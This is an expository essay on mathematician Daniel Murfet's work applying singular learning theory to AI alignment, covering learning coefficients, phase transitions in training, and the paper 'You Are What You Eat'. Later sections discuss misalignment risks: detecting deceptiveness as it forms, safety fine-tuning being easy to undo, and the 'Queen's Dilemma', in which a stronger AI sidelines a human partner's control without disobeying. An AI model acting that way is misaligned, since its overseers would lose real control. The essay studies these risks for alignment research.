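# Daniel Murfet's case for singular learning theory as a foundation for AI alignment

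## Up to mid-2023: from algebraic geometry to a theory of learning

Daniel Murfet is an Australian mathematician who works on the theory of deep learning and its use in AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. He trained in algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes formed by solutions to polynomial equations, and taught for years at the University of Melbourne. According to his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at the nonprofit Timaeus. In *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution featuring Murfet and his colleague Jesse Hoogland, the host Nathan Labenz notes that Murfet gave up tenure to make the move. In June 2026 Murfet joined the founding team of Sequent, since renamed Resolution.

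Murfet argues that aligning AI requires a mathematical account of how training data becomes structure inside a neural network. He thinks the best start on one is singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has been developing since about 2000. Watanabe proved the core theorems. Before 2023, Murfet and his coauthors made the case that deep learning researchers should care about these theorems, and ran some first small tests.

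### From linear logic to Watanabe's book

Murfet wrote his doctorate under Amnon Neeman at the Australian National University. His notes from that time, which he put on his website (Murfet 2016), cover topics from sheaves to derived categories. The publications on his University of Melbourne staff page are on similar subjects, and include a 2016 paper with Nils Carqueville on Landau-Ginzburg models, which string theorists also study. He then spent several years on linear logic, in which an assumption is a resource that a proof uses up. In 2018 he and his former student James Clift wrote two papers on Turing machines in linear logic, one of them about how to take a Turing machine's derivative.

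Murfet at first watched deep learning from a distance. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, he says that friends from his postdoc at UCLA drew his attention to it in the early 2010s. He came to take it seriously as science because of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, who found that the error of deep learning systems falls along a predictable curve as their training data grows.

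His first paper in the field, *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (Clift, Doryn and colleagues, 2019), came out of the logic. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, updates its representation of each item (a word, say) by scoring its pairing with every other item using a dot product, then mixing in information according to the scores. The paper added a second kind of attention that scores triples. Item i attends to a pair (j, k), with a score that depends on the angles between three vectors, and receives the tensor product of what j and k carry. In linear logic, the tensor product represents having two resources at once. Scoring every triple among N items takes about N³ steps, so the paper restricts j and k to about √N auxiliary items, which brings the number of steps back to the N² of ordinary attention.

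They tested the design on a puzzle game in which an agent picks up coloured keys to open locked boxes. Each key works once, so "a green key gets you a blue key" is an implication in linear logic rather than ordinary logic. In their version, the last box needs two keys, and some boxes are traps that use up a key the player will need later. An agent with the new attention did better on these puzzles than one with standard attention. The result covers only one game with a built-in logical structure, and they asked only for further investigation. After this work on building mathematics into a network, Murfet asked what he could learn through mathematics about networks that other people had designed and trained.

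Murfet had already seen a candidate answer in Watanabe's 2009 textbook, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, which applies Murfet's own specialty to statistics. He told AXRP that when he first opened the book, he thought this "can't possibly be true". He closed it, looked at other things, and came back to it later.

### Why neural networks are singular

A neural network has a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written w. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with those parameters predicts its data, and training lowers it. Usually one trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small downhill steps on samples of the data and ends at a single w. A Bayesian statistician keeps every w in play. After n examples, the Bayesian posterior gives each w a probability proportional to

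φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w)),

where Lₙ is the average loss on those n examples and φ is the prior, the weighting one started with. Parameters that predict badly lose probability exponentially fast as n grows.

Classical statistics assumes a regular model, one in which different parameters always give different predictions and even an infinitesimal change to the parameters changes the predictions. A straight-line fit is the usual example. The posterior of a regular model settles into a Gaussian, a bell-shaped peak around one best parameter, which narrows as more data comes in.

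Neural networks break both assumptions. A ReLU neuron, for example, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If its incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, an input of 1 contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one gives 4 × 1.5, which is also 6, and the contribution stays the same for every other input too. Any positive scaling factor works, so a whole curve of parameters gives the same predictions, and the posterior cannot concentrate at one point on it. This freedom to change parameters without changing the loss is called degeneracy, and a model that has it is called singular.

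Rescaling alone would be a technicality, because it takes much the same form everywhere and one could treat all the rescaled copies as a single network. Murfet calls such symmetries boring, and is interested in degeneracy that differs from one solution to another. For example, suppose a neuron has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, and the right output is always zero. The network is correct if a = 0, whatever b is, and also if b = 0, whatever a is, so the correct parameters form a cross. Away from the centre, one can move freely only along the arm. At the centre one can move along either arm, but not both at once, which is not possible at any point on a smooth curve. Such points are called singularities, and algebraic geometers have spent more than a century learning to handle them.

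### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory attaches a number to this geometry. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain it through volume. Pick a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it follows the law

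V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (In general, a power of log ε multiplies the right-hand side.) The loss here is the population loss, the average over all the data the source could produce.

- The loss is a sum of ten squares, w₁² + … + w₁₀². The parameters within tolerance fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to (√ε)¹⁰ = ε⁵. So λ = 5.
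- There are ten parameters but the loss is a sum of only eight squares. Two parameters are free and contribute a fixed amount of volume however small ε is. The other eight contribute (√ε)⁸ = ε⁴, and λ = 4.
- There is one parameter and the loss is w⁴. The tolerance allows w to lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first volume by a factor of 10²⁰, the second by 10¹⁶, and the third by only 10.

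In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so 2λ counts the parameters. In the second case 2λ can still be read as a count, with eight effective parameters out of ten. That reading fails in the third case, where only one value of w minimises w⁴ but the minimum is so flat that the parameter counts for half of an ordinary one. This is also why Murfet objects to measuring the "flatness" of a minimum by its curvature, as deep learning researchers often do. In a regular model curvature changes the constant c, but the exponent affects the volume far more once ε is small.

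A lower λ means a more degenerate solution, and a simpler one in the sense that it takes less precision to write down. Halving a small tolerance requires about λ extra bits. Watanabe defined the coefficient for the whole parameter space. The version for a single solution, the local learning coefficient (LLC), was implicit in his work. After the period covered in this section, Lau and colleagues made it explicit and introduced a way to estimate it in large networks.

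### Accuracy against simplicity

The coefficient matters because it controls how much probability the posterior gives to a region of parameters. Add up φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over the region around a solution w*, take the logarithm and change the sign. The result is the region's free energy, and the lower it is, the more probable the region. Watanabe proved that for large n

free energy ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n.

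A rough argument gives the same formula. Only parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much to the sum, and by the volume law they occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The sum is therefore about exp(−n·Lₙ(w*)) · n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is about n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n.

The first term rewards accuracy and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity and grows far more slowly. Suppose solution A has λ = 4, and solution B has λ = 5 but a loss lower by 0.01. The posterior sits mostly on the simpler, less accurate A until 0.01·n exceeds log n, at about 650 examples, and then shifts to B. This shift is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense, and it has no equivalent in the classical picture, where the posterior is a single narrowing peak. The formula leaves out smaller terms that nobody understands well, and Murfet conceded on the AXRP podcast that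 these could in principle hide the jumps in real systems, even toy ones.

A second theorem follows almost at once. The Bayesian generalisation error measures how far one's predictions are from the true distribution when one averages over all parameters, weighted by the posterior. Apart from the noise in the data itself, its expected value is the amount by which the expected free energy rises with one more example. Since λ·log n grows by about λ/n per example,

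generalisation error ≈ λ/n.

With 1,000 examples, a coefficient of 5 gives an error of about 0.005, and a coefficient of 4 gives about 0.004. The number of parameters no longer appears in the formula. Watanabe (2000), in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, had already reported that singular models can have far lower complexity than the classical formula predicts, and a smaller generalisation error than regular models. But the theorem is about a posterior average that nobody can compute for a large network. Whether a low coefficient explains why networks trained by SGD generalise well is a separate and harder question.

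### "Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good"

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) was Murfet's first paper on SLT, and it invited other researchers into the subject. It pointed out that specialists had known for nearly twenty years that neural networks are singular, but deep learning theorists had hardly noticed. Researchers still used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around the trained parameters and involves dividing by the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The paper proved that this determinant is zero at a correct solution of any ReLU network with at least one nonzero weight or bias on a hidden neuron.

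The same mistake affects the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models, which penalises a model with d parameters by (d/2)·log n. By that score, one should almost never choose a deep network. With Watanabe's λ in place of d/2, the penalty may be far smaller, and the success of huge networks looks less strange. The title "Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good" refers to the paper's claim that a network with very many parameters can have a low generalisation error only because it has singularities.

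They ran two sets of experiments, both tiny even by the standards of 2020. One set estimated λ for a network with five hidden neurons and 21 parameters. They built target functions out of three, four and five neurons, drew 1,000 data points, and sampled from the posterior by a Monte Carlo method. The estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. A regular model of that size would have a λ of 10.5, and allowing for the obvious rescalings only lowers this to 8 for the five-neuron target. They took the gap as evidence of degeneracy well beyond rescaling, but they had no exact value to check the estimates against, so a fault in the sampling could account for part of it. They also reported that λ rises with the complexity of the target, as the theory predicts. This finding is much weaker than the first, because the estimates rise by only about 0.015 at each step and their standard deviations go up to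 0.027.

The other set of experiments tested whether averaging over the posterior works better than using a single trained network. Full averaging was not feasible, so the authors froze the early layers after training and sampled only the last one or two. To measure how fast the error fell with more data, they fitted its slope against 1/n, where a lower slope is better. In one set-up, the slope was 5.3 for the single trained network and 3.1 when they sampled the last two layers. The Laplace approximation performed very badly. It failed numerically on two layers and gave a slope above 1,000 on the last layer alone, where the authors had expected it to be sound. Sampling one layer often worked better than sampling two, which they had not expected and attributed to the sampler's difficulty with singular posteriors.

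The paper ended with a list of what was missing. Nobody knew how SGD relates to the posterior or how to estimate λ for a modern network. Much of the theory also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, which will not hold for real data.

### The Melbourne group

Few people outside Watanabe's circle in Japan were working on this, and Murfet began teaching it publicly. His website, The Rising Sea, lists his lecture notes along with talks and classes at metauni, a network of virtual spaces built on the game platform Roblox and the chat service Discord. He gave an introduction to deep learning theory there in January 2021 and helped teach a class on algebraic geometry in June 2022. A seminar on SLT ran from 2022 to 2023, and *Singular Learning Theory 2026* (2026), a recent course page, still lists it as a resource.

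The seminar's reading list, which the Alignment Forum reproduces as *Singular Learning Theory*, includes four Melbourne master's theses alongside Watanabe's two textbooks. Liam Carroll wrote one in 2021 on phase transitions in neural networks, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts wrote another in 2022 on degeneracy. Both have coauthored papers with Murfet, as have his doctoral student Edmund Lau and his Melbourne colleague Susan Wei. Carroll also wrote *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of online explainers, under Murfet's supervision. It opens by warning that although the theorems are proven, their relevance to modern deep learning and to alignment is "still speculative".

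### The turn to alignment

Murfet came to SLT out of scientific curiosity. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped build a research agenda on the theory, raised the question of alignment. Murfet did not answer his first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted and asked what SLT could contribute, Murfet replied that he did not think it was useful for alignment. The alignment research he could follow as a mathematician, such as the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed far from statistical learning. The theory also seemed far from practice, because the link between the posterior and SGD was unproven.

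He gave AXRP several reasons for changing his mind. He had read a good deal of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s about controlling intelligent machines. Murfet had thought the problem was serious but not pressing, "because AI didn't work". Separately, the scaling results had convinced him that AI would work. He thought progress depended on something universal about learning from data and would continue as people built bigger systems, without a long run of clever inventions. He had not connected the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel's questions led him to. Conversations with Farrugia-Roberts, the person around him who cared most about alignment, also helped change his mind.

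The other reason was personal. Murfet saw his mathematics as a contribution to a collective human effort to understand the world. He could add a result perhaps decades before somebody else got to it, and that seemed worth a working life. If machines would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents of electricity, bringing a result forward by some years meant much less. The more he believed this, the harder he found it to continue his old research.

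None of that shows that SLT in particular can help. Murfet had a different argument for this. In an early online comment, he described alignment as a problem that comes in waves, where solving one only gives us the chance to face the next. Physicists had to rely on abstract mathematics once they reached scales at which intuition failed, and he expected the same of people studying ever larger learning machines. By mid-2023 he also had a concrete proposal. If the posterior jumps from one kind of solution to another, a network might acquire its structure in stages during training, much as an embryo does, and researchers could study those stages as developmental biologists would. He has since called the proposal quite speculative for its time, because it assumed that SGD behaves enough like the posterior for the stages to appear.

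## 2023 to 2024: measuring how networks develop during training

### From the Berkeley summit to Timaeus

Researchers in SLT and AI alignment held their first joint conference in Berkeley in June and July 2023. Watanabe gave the keynote, and the organisers recorded more than 20 hours of lectures. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023), published to mark the end of the conference, turned Murfet's idea that networks develop in stages, as embryos do, into a research agenda. Murfet was one of its four authors.

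Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually take a neural network that has finished training and look for circuits, groups of weights that together carry out a computation. Murfet and his coauthors proposed studying how this structure forms during training, one phase transition at a time. Other researchers had already reported sudden changes during training, such as the appearance of induction heads, which let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. Murfet and his coauthors expected transitions to be easy to spot because measurable quantities change sharply during them. They also hoped that different networks would go through similar transitions, much as every mouse is unique but has the same organs in the same places.

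For alignment, the modest aim was to learn when a network's structure changes and which weights are involved, so that people testing the network know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could step in or stop the training run when a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness starts to form. The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that this case was undersold. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so an overseer can extrapolate its behaviour, but this extrapolation fails at the transitions.

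The agenda also listed ways it could fail. Transitions might account for only a small part of a network's structure, or happen so often that researchers could not tell the important ones from the rest. Each transition might involve most of the network at once, so researchers would still have to interpret the whole network. The structures might also be real but impossible to combine into an account of the finished model. When a reader asked whether transitions could be predicted, Murfet replied that in a toy model the learning coefficient seemed to show a transition under way before the network's performance did. He did not know whether this would be early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

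The authors gave themselves six months for a first round of checks. In October 2023 three of them launched Timaeus, a nonprofit to carry out the work, with a grant of $142,000. Jesse Hoogland became its executive director, Stan van Wingerden ran operations and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy. Murfet stayed at the University of Melbourne, and the launch announcement credited him with establishing the agenda.

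### Estimating the local learning coefficient

To find transitions, the group needed a number it could measure at any point in training. The obvious candidate was the local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent that controls how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks. But mathematicians could calculate it exactly for only a few models, and Murfet told AXRP that a single model could occupy a doctoral student. Estimating it seemed to require accurate samples from the Bayesian posterior, which he doubted anybody would ever get for a large network. He was "extremely pessimistic" until Susan Wei and Edmund Lau tried stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an approximate sampler that needs little compute.

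The method of Lau and colleagues works as follows.

1. Take the trained parameters w* and record their loss, Lₙ(w*), on n examples.
2. Starting from w*, take many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss of a random batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise.
3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the points that the rest of them visit.
4. Subtract Lₙ(w*) from this average and multiply by nβ:

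estimated LLC = nβ · (average Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)).

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the loss constrains the sampler. It is usually set to 1/log n, based on a theorem Watanabe published in 2013. With a million examples, log n is about 13.8 and nβ about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an LLC of about 72.

The formula follows from the volume law if we ignore the pull towards w* and assume the sampler draws from the posterior at inverse temperature β. The probability of visiting a given point whose loss is ε above the minimum is then proportional to exp(−nβε). The amount of parameter space with that loss is proportional to ε^(λ−1), from the derivative of the volume ε^λ. Together, these give an average ε of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. In a degenerate region, many random moves leave the loss unchanged, so the average rise in loss and the estimate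 are both small.

Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so the method is usable on large networks. But SGLD uses only a small batch of data at a time, which removes the mathematical guarantee that the samples are right. The accuracy of the estimates therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### How far to trust the estimates

Checking the accuracy of the estimates requires networks whose true learning coefficients are known. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi worked out these coefficients for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear step in between. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated many such networks at random, with up to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values, even when SGD had to find the minimum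 first. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, SGLD also agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. This shows that using only part of the data at each step does little harm, but both samplers could still be wrong, because nobody has an exact value for such a network.

Murfet was surprised by how well the method did on deep linear networks, but he told AXRP in May 2024 that they are less degenerate than real networks in important ways. He said "we have basically no idea" how accurate the estimates are for language models, and he thought their absolute values were probably wrong. He had more confidence in changes in the estimates, because the estimate jumps as it should when a deep linear network goes through a known transition.

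Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. The training loss could not be used to distinguish the networks, since it reached zero in most runs. These results are consistent with the LLC measuring a kind of simplicity that helps networks generalise, but they do not establish causation.

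In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues still could not guarantee that the absolute values of their estimates for transformers were accurate. But they had reason to think the order was right, so that if one part of a network gets a higher estimate than another, its true coefficient is higher too. They also pointed out that the formula assumes w* is a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training, when the group most often uses it.

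### Two kinds of phase transition

A Bayesian phase transition is a jump by the posterior from one solution to another as the amount of data grows. SGD has only a single set of parameters at a time. A dynamical transition happens when these parameters stay near one critical point of the loss, where its slope is zero, and then move to another. The loss usually plateaus, drops suddenly and plateaus again. Watanabe's theorems cover only Bayesian transitions.

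The 2023 agenda acknowledged that a training run is like a single particle, and that physicists do not speak of phase transitions in a single particle. It still conjectured that most of the "phase transitions" reported in training were genuine in SLT's sense, because the shape of the loss governs both the posterior and the path of SGD.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues tested this in a network small enough to study both kinds of transition. The network takes in six numbers, only one of them nonzero at a time, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its weights correspond to six arrows in a plane, one for each input. The researchers proved that the loss has critical points where the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows point to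 the corners and the network ignores the sixth input, while in the hexagon it represents all six.

The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048, but a higher LLC, 8.5. Using the sixth input constrains two more weights and a bias, each of which adds 0.5 to the LLC. By the free energy formula, the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. The authors drew samples from the posterior for ten data sets at each size, sorted them by shape, and found the switch between 600 and 700. Below about 400 examples the shapes were hard to classify, and the authors advise against reading much into the match there. This is good evidence that the jumps can happen at realistic sample sizes. The theorems alone don't establish this, because they hold only as n goes to infinity.

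Then they trained the same network by SGD, starting one set of runs near a four-sided solution to make transitions easier to see. The loss fell in stages, with plateaus at the critical points they had classified, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. But no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, which was the clearest transition in the posterior. This may be because a barrier of high loss separates the two shapes or because the move is very unlikely at any given step.

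Chen and colleagues concluded that either kind of transition can occur without the other. They proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some number of examples. This requires the second solution to have a lower loss and a higher LLC. In their analysis, every transition they saw in training had such an antecedent, except for two where the result was unclear. The hypothesis is useful because researchers can check the LLC condition in much larger networks, but the evidence for it comes from one toy model.

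### Stages in a small language model

The next test was on a language model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. They estimated its LLC throughout training and, following Murfet's idea, used plateaus, moments when the estimate briefly stops rising or falling, to divide training into stages. They then looked for what had changed in each stage.

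| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads in the first layer learn to look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer, and the model starts to learn from earlier text |
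| After 17,000 | The authors found no significant change |

The loss curve barely shows these stages. Murfet told AXRP that reading them off its small bumps alone would seem like reading tea leaves. They could be identified from the LLC without prior knowledge of what the model was learning, and training runs from different random starting points gave similar divisions. A second, smaller transformer trained on regression problems also had five stages. But the researchers set the boundaries first and then looked for matching changes, using measures suited to an architecture that others had already studied closely. That is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. They did not claim to have shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, or that other transformers develop in the same way.

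In the third stage, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the LLC fell as the first part of the induction mechanism was forming, so the model was getting simpler as it improved. This is hard to reconcile with the standard Bayesian account, in which the posterior moves to more accurate but more complex solutions as the number of examples, n, grows. A solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC has a lower free energy than the old one at every large n, so there is no critical n at which the posterior switches. Hoogland and colleagues noted that a fall in the LLC does lower the free energy, but left a full explanation as an open problem.

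### Following single attention heads

A larger difficulty was that the loss of a big language model falls smoothly. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether phase transitions mattered for such models, Murfet said that nobody knew. Preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, with 160 million parameters, showed stages broadly like those of the small model. Murfet guessed that a large network learns many things at once. While one structure is stuck on a plateau, another part of the network may be memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. If so, researchers should look for transitions in particular weights and on particular kinds of data.

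Murfet proposed using the refined LLC to do this. It measures one part of a network by letting the sampler move only the weights in that part while all the others stay fixed. One can also replace the training data with another kind, such as computer code, to measure how much the part matters for that data. Wang and colleagues applied both methods to the sixteen attention heads of a two-layer model like the one in the earlier experiment. An attention head is a component that picks out which earlier tokens to draw information from.

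The LLC curves of the heads looked alike at first and separated as training went on. When the authors grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the jobs they had separately identified from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as copying a pattern or closing a bracket, ended with a lower LLC than heads that had memorised many common word sequences. So the LLC appears to track something like the length of the description needed for what a head does.

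At the end of training, two induction heads had almost the same LLC when measured on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC when measured on code. The authors predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested the prediction by ablation, which means disabling a head and seeing which predictions get worse. Disabling this head mainly hurt predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. This is stronger evidence than the matching of stages after the fact, because the prediction was based on the LLC and then supported by an independent test.

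The refined LLC also led them to a mechanism that nobody had described before. Early in training, heads in both layers separately memorised simple word sequences. The estimates suggested that, from about the third stage, some first-layer heads were losing information about those sequences, although they still helped to predict longer ones. The researchers suspected that these heads had started to pass information to the second layer, and tested this on a second-layer head that closes brackets. Late in training, that head relied on the first-layer heads when a quotation sat inside a pair of parentheses, but hardly at all for a single pair. These results come from a transformer small enough for researchers to inspect every head by hand.

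### Objections

When Timaeus launched, one commenter complained that people used "phase transition" for any S-shaped drop in the loss, and asked whether anyone had established real ones outside toy models. In reply, Murfet distinguished Bayesian from dynamical transitions and agreed that the link between them was not obvious. He said that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy size, but that one could be "reasonably confident" they exist. He argued that if a network moves to a solution with a lower loss and a higher LLC, the posterior should make the same move at some large enough n. This argument works for any stage in which the LLC rises, but does not cover the third stage of the small language model, which the group reported a few months later.

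Another worry was that a detector of transitions would go off constantly. Timaeus's side replied that transitions probably come in a range of sizes. The large ones, such as the start of learning from context, are the easiest to find, and the small ones are too hard to detect to set it off constantly. Timaeus's side also said the programme could fail if there are a few large transitions that people can find without new theory, none of medium size, and the ones that matter for alignment are all so small that finding them takes huge amounts of computing or much better ideas.

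Around the end of 2024, Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the agenda on the forum LessWrong. Kosoy called it one of the most interesting in alignment, because it addressed deep learning directly with a mathematical tool that might be adequate, but thought it overemphasised phase transitions. SLT might explain why networks generalise whether or not transitions matter, and alignment needs that explanation because a method that works in training must also work in new situations. Murfet had agreed on AXRP that the link between the LLC and generalisation was fundamental. Applying that link to trained networks would require showing that the end points of SGD resemble samples from the posterior, which nobody had done and very few people were trying to do.

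Kosoy also named two missing pieces. The first was an account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. Murfet had likewise said on AXRP that theorists knew little about deep nonlinear networks. The second was an account of the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so SGD cannot be performing it. Kosoy suggested extending SLT to a tractable algorithm, perhaps a sampler that approaches the posterior over time, and looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long it takes.

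Murfet did not expect anyone to close this gap soon, but he did not think the experiments had to wait. The LLC describes how the loss changes when one perturbs the weights, which is meaningful whether or not SGD behaves like the posterior. If the measurements keep matching structures that people can confirm by other means, he said, the missing proof will seem "a little bit academic". That is a fair defence of the LLC as a measuring instrument, but without the proof, no one can use Watanabe's theorems to predict which solution SGD will reach.

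## 2024 to 2025: why alignment may depend on which patterns the data teaches

By early 2024 Murfet's group could watch structure form in small networks, but had only sketched how this would help align a large one. He set out the argument on AXRP in May 2024. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) developed it the following February. Murfet is the last of its eight authors, and the first, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, is also an algebraic geometer.

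### From data to behaviour

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Developers align a model mainly by choosing what it trains on.
2. The training data shapes the structure that forms inside the model.
3. That structure decides how the model behaves in situations unlike its training.
4. Models with the same test results can differ inside.

If all four hold, good test results do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Developers who want a guarantee need to understand how training data shapes a model's internal structure.

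Developers don't write the behaviour they want directly into a model's weights. They fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour, or have people compare its answers and then train it towards the ones they prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this to industrial chemistry, in which engineers choose the ingredients and the conditions. AI engineers can use scaling laws to predict the loss roughly, but unlike chemists they don't know in advance what properties the trained model will have.

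The evidence that data shapes structure comes mostly from small systems. Deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations in their data first, and the small transformers that Murfet's group studied learned pairs of tokens before longer patterns. On AXRP, Murfet added that many different networks seem to learn similar representations, which would be hard to explain unless the data they share is responsible.

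The claim about new situations is partly a truism, since any difference in behaviour must come from a difference in the weights. The paper's argument requires the stronger claim that this difference lies in algorithms and representations that researchers could find and recognise. According to the paper itself, the connection between such structure and generalisation "remains to be mathematically clarified".

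### Deep and shallow patterns

In 2022 the alignment researcher Nate Soares wrote that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Murfet agrees that this is the core technical problem, and restates it in terms of data. Some patterns explain many observations. Soares gives the example of arithmetic. A model trained on enough scenes may learn to count because counting helps predict many of them. Reasoning and planning may be patterns of this kind. The patterns in the examples that developers add to make a model honest or obedient explain far fewer observations. If training embeds the widely useful patterns more deeply in the network, a large change in conditions could disrupt the model's good behavior but leave its capabilities intact.

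Researchers have shown precise versions of this in several simplified settings. Deep linear networks learn stronger patterns earlier and more robustly. Infinitely wide neural networks and kernel regression, an older statistical method, also learn functions that match the strongest patterns faster and generalise better on them. For language models, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite others' findings that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo. This shows that the training is shallow, but not that capabilities would survive the same treatment better, and they concede that little is known about how the two compare. Murfet hopes that SLT can eventually measure how well a structure withstands changes in the data, which the LLC alone does not do.

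A model may also learn deep patterns that nobody wants it to act on. Murfet's post *The Queen's Dilemma* imagines a person and a much stronger AI playing chess on the same side, with the person choosing some of the queen's moves. The AI can improve the team's chances by arranging the board so that those choices hardly matter, which leaves the person with a formal say but no real control. A highly capable system that has learned from its data how poor human decisions are might sideline people in the same way without disobeying them.

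### When a simpler solution wins

Even if the developers' data is perfect, so that the behaviour they want has the lowest possible loss, a Bayesian learner could still prefer a different behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show this using Watanabe's free energy formula.

They compare two solutions, one simple and misaligned, the other aligned but more complex. Write Δλ for the amount by which the aligned solution's LLC is higher, and Δℓ for the amount by which its loss is lower. With n examples,

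log-odds in favour of the misaligned solution ≈ Δλ·log n − Δℓ·n.

The misaligned solution is therefore more probable as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ.

With a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000, and the posterior switches from favoring the misaligned solution to favoring the aligned one at about 9,100 examples. At 5,000 examples, the log-odds are about 35, or more than a quadrillion to one for the misaligned solution. At 20,000, they are about −101, which favors the aligned solution even more strongly.

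If the loss gap is only 0.001, the flip happens at about 117,000 examples. This case is more worrying because the loss is an average over all the data, so two solutions that differ only in rare situations have nearly the same loss, even if those situations matter a lot.

The paper assumes that the misaligned solution is the simpler one, which does not follow from the calculation. It defends this assumption by noting that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that complies on most training inputs could need fewer effective parameters than a faithful version. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the coefficients of the two solutions for any real case of misalignment.

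The calculation also assumes that the smaller terms in the formula cancel. A critical forum post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that when data is finite, the approximation's errors can be very large for networks with many parameters, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. This objection applies directly to the example, which depends entirely on behavior at finite n. The example shows how a perfect specification could fail, but its figure of 9,100 is not a forecast for any real network.

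### An experiment with two solutions

The formula describes the posterior, but developers train models with SGD. The position paper cites an experiment from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that SGD can make the same tradeoff.

They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, called the task, stay the same throughout a sequence, and the model must infer them from earlier pairs to predict the next y. The researchers drew the tasks from a fixed list, whose length they varied from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a version with a new task for every sequence.

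The model can do well either by memorising the list and working out which of its tasks best fit the pairs so far, or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for tasks the model has never seen. For any finite list, memorising gives the lower loss on the training distribution, though the advantage shrinks as the list grows.

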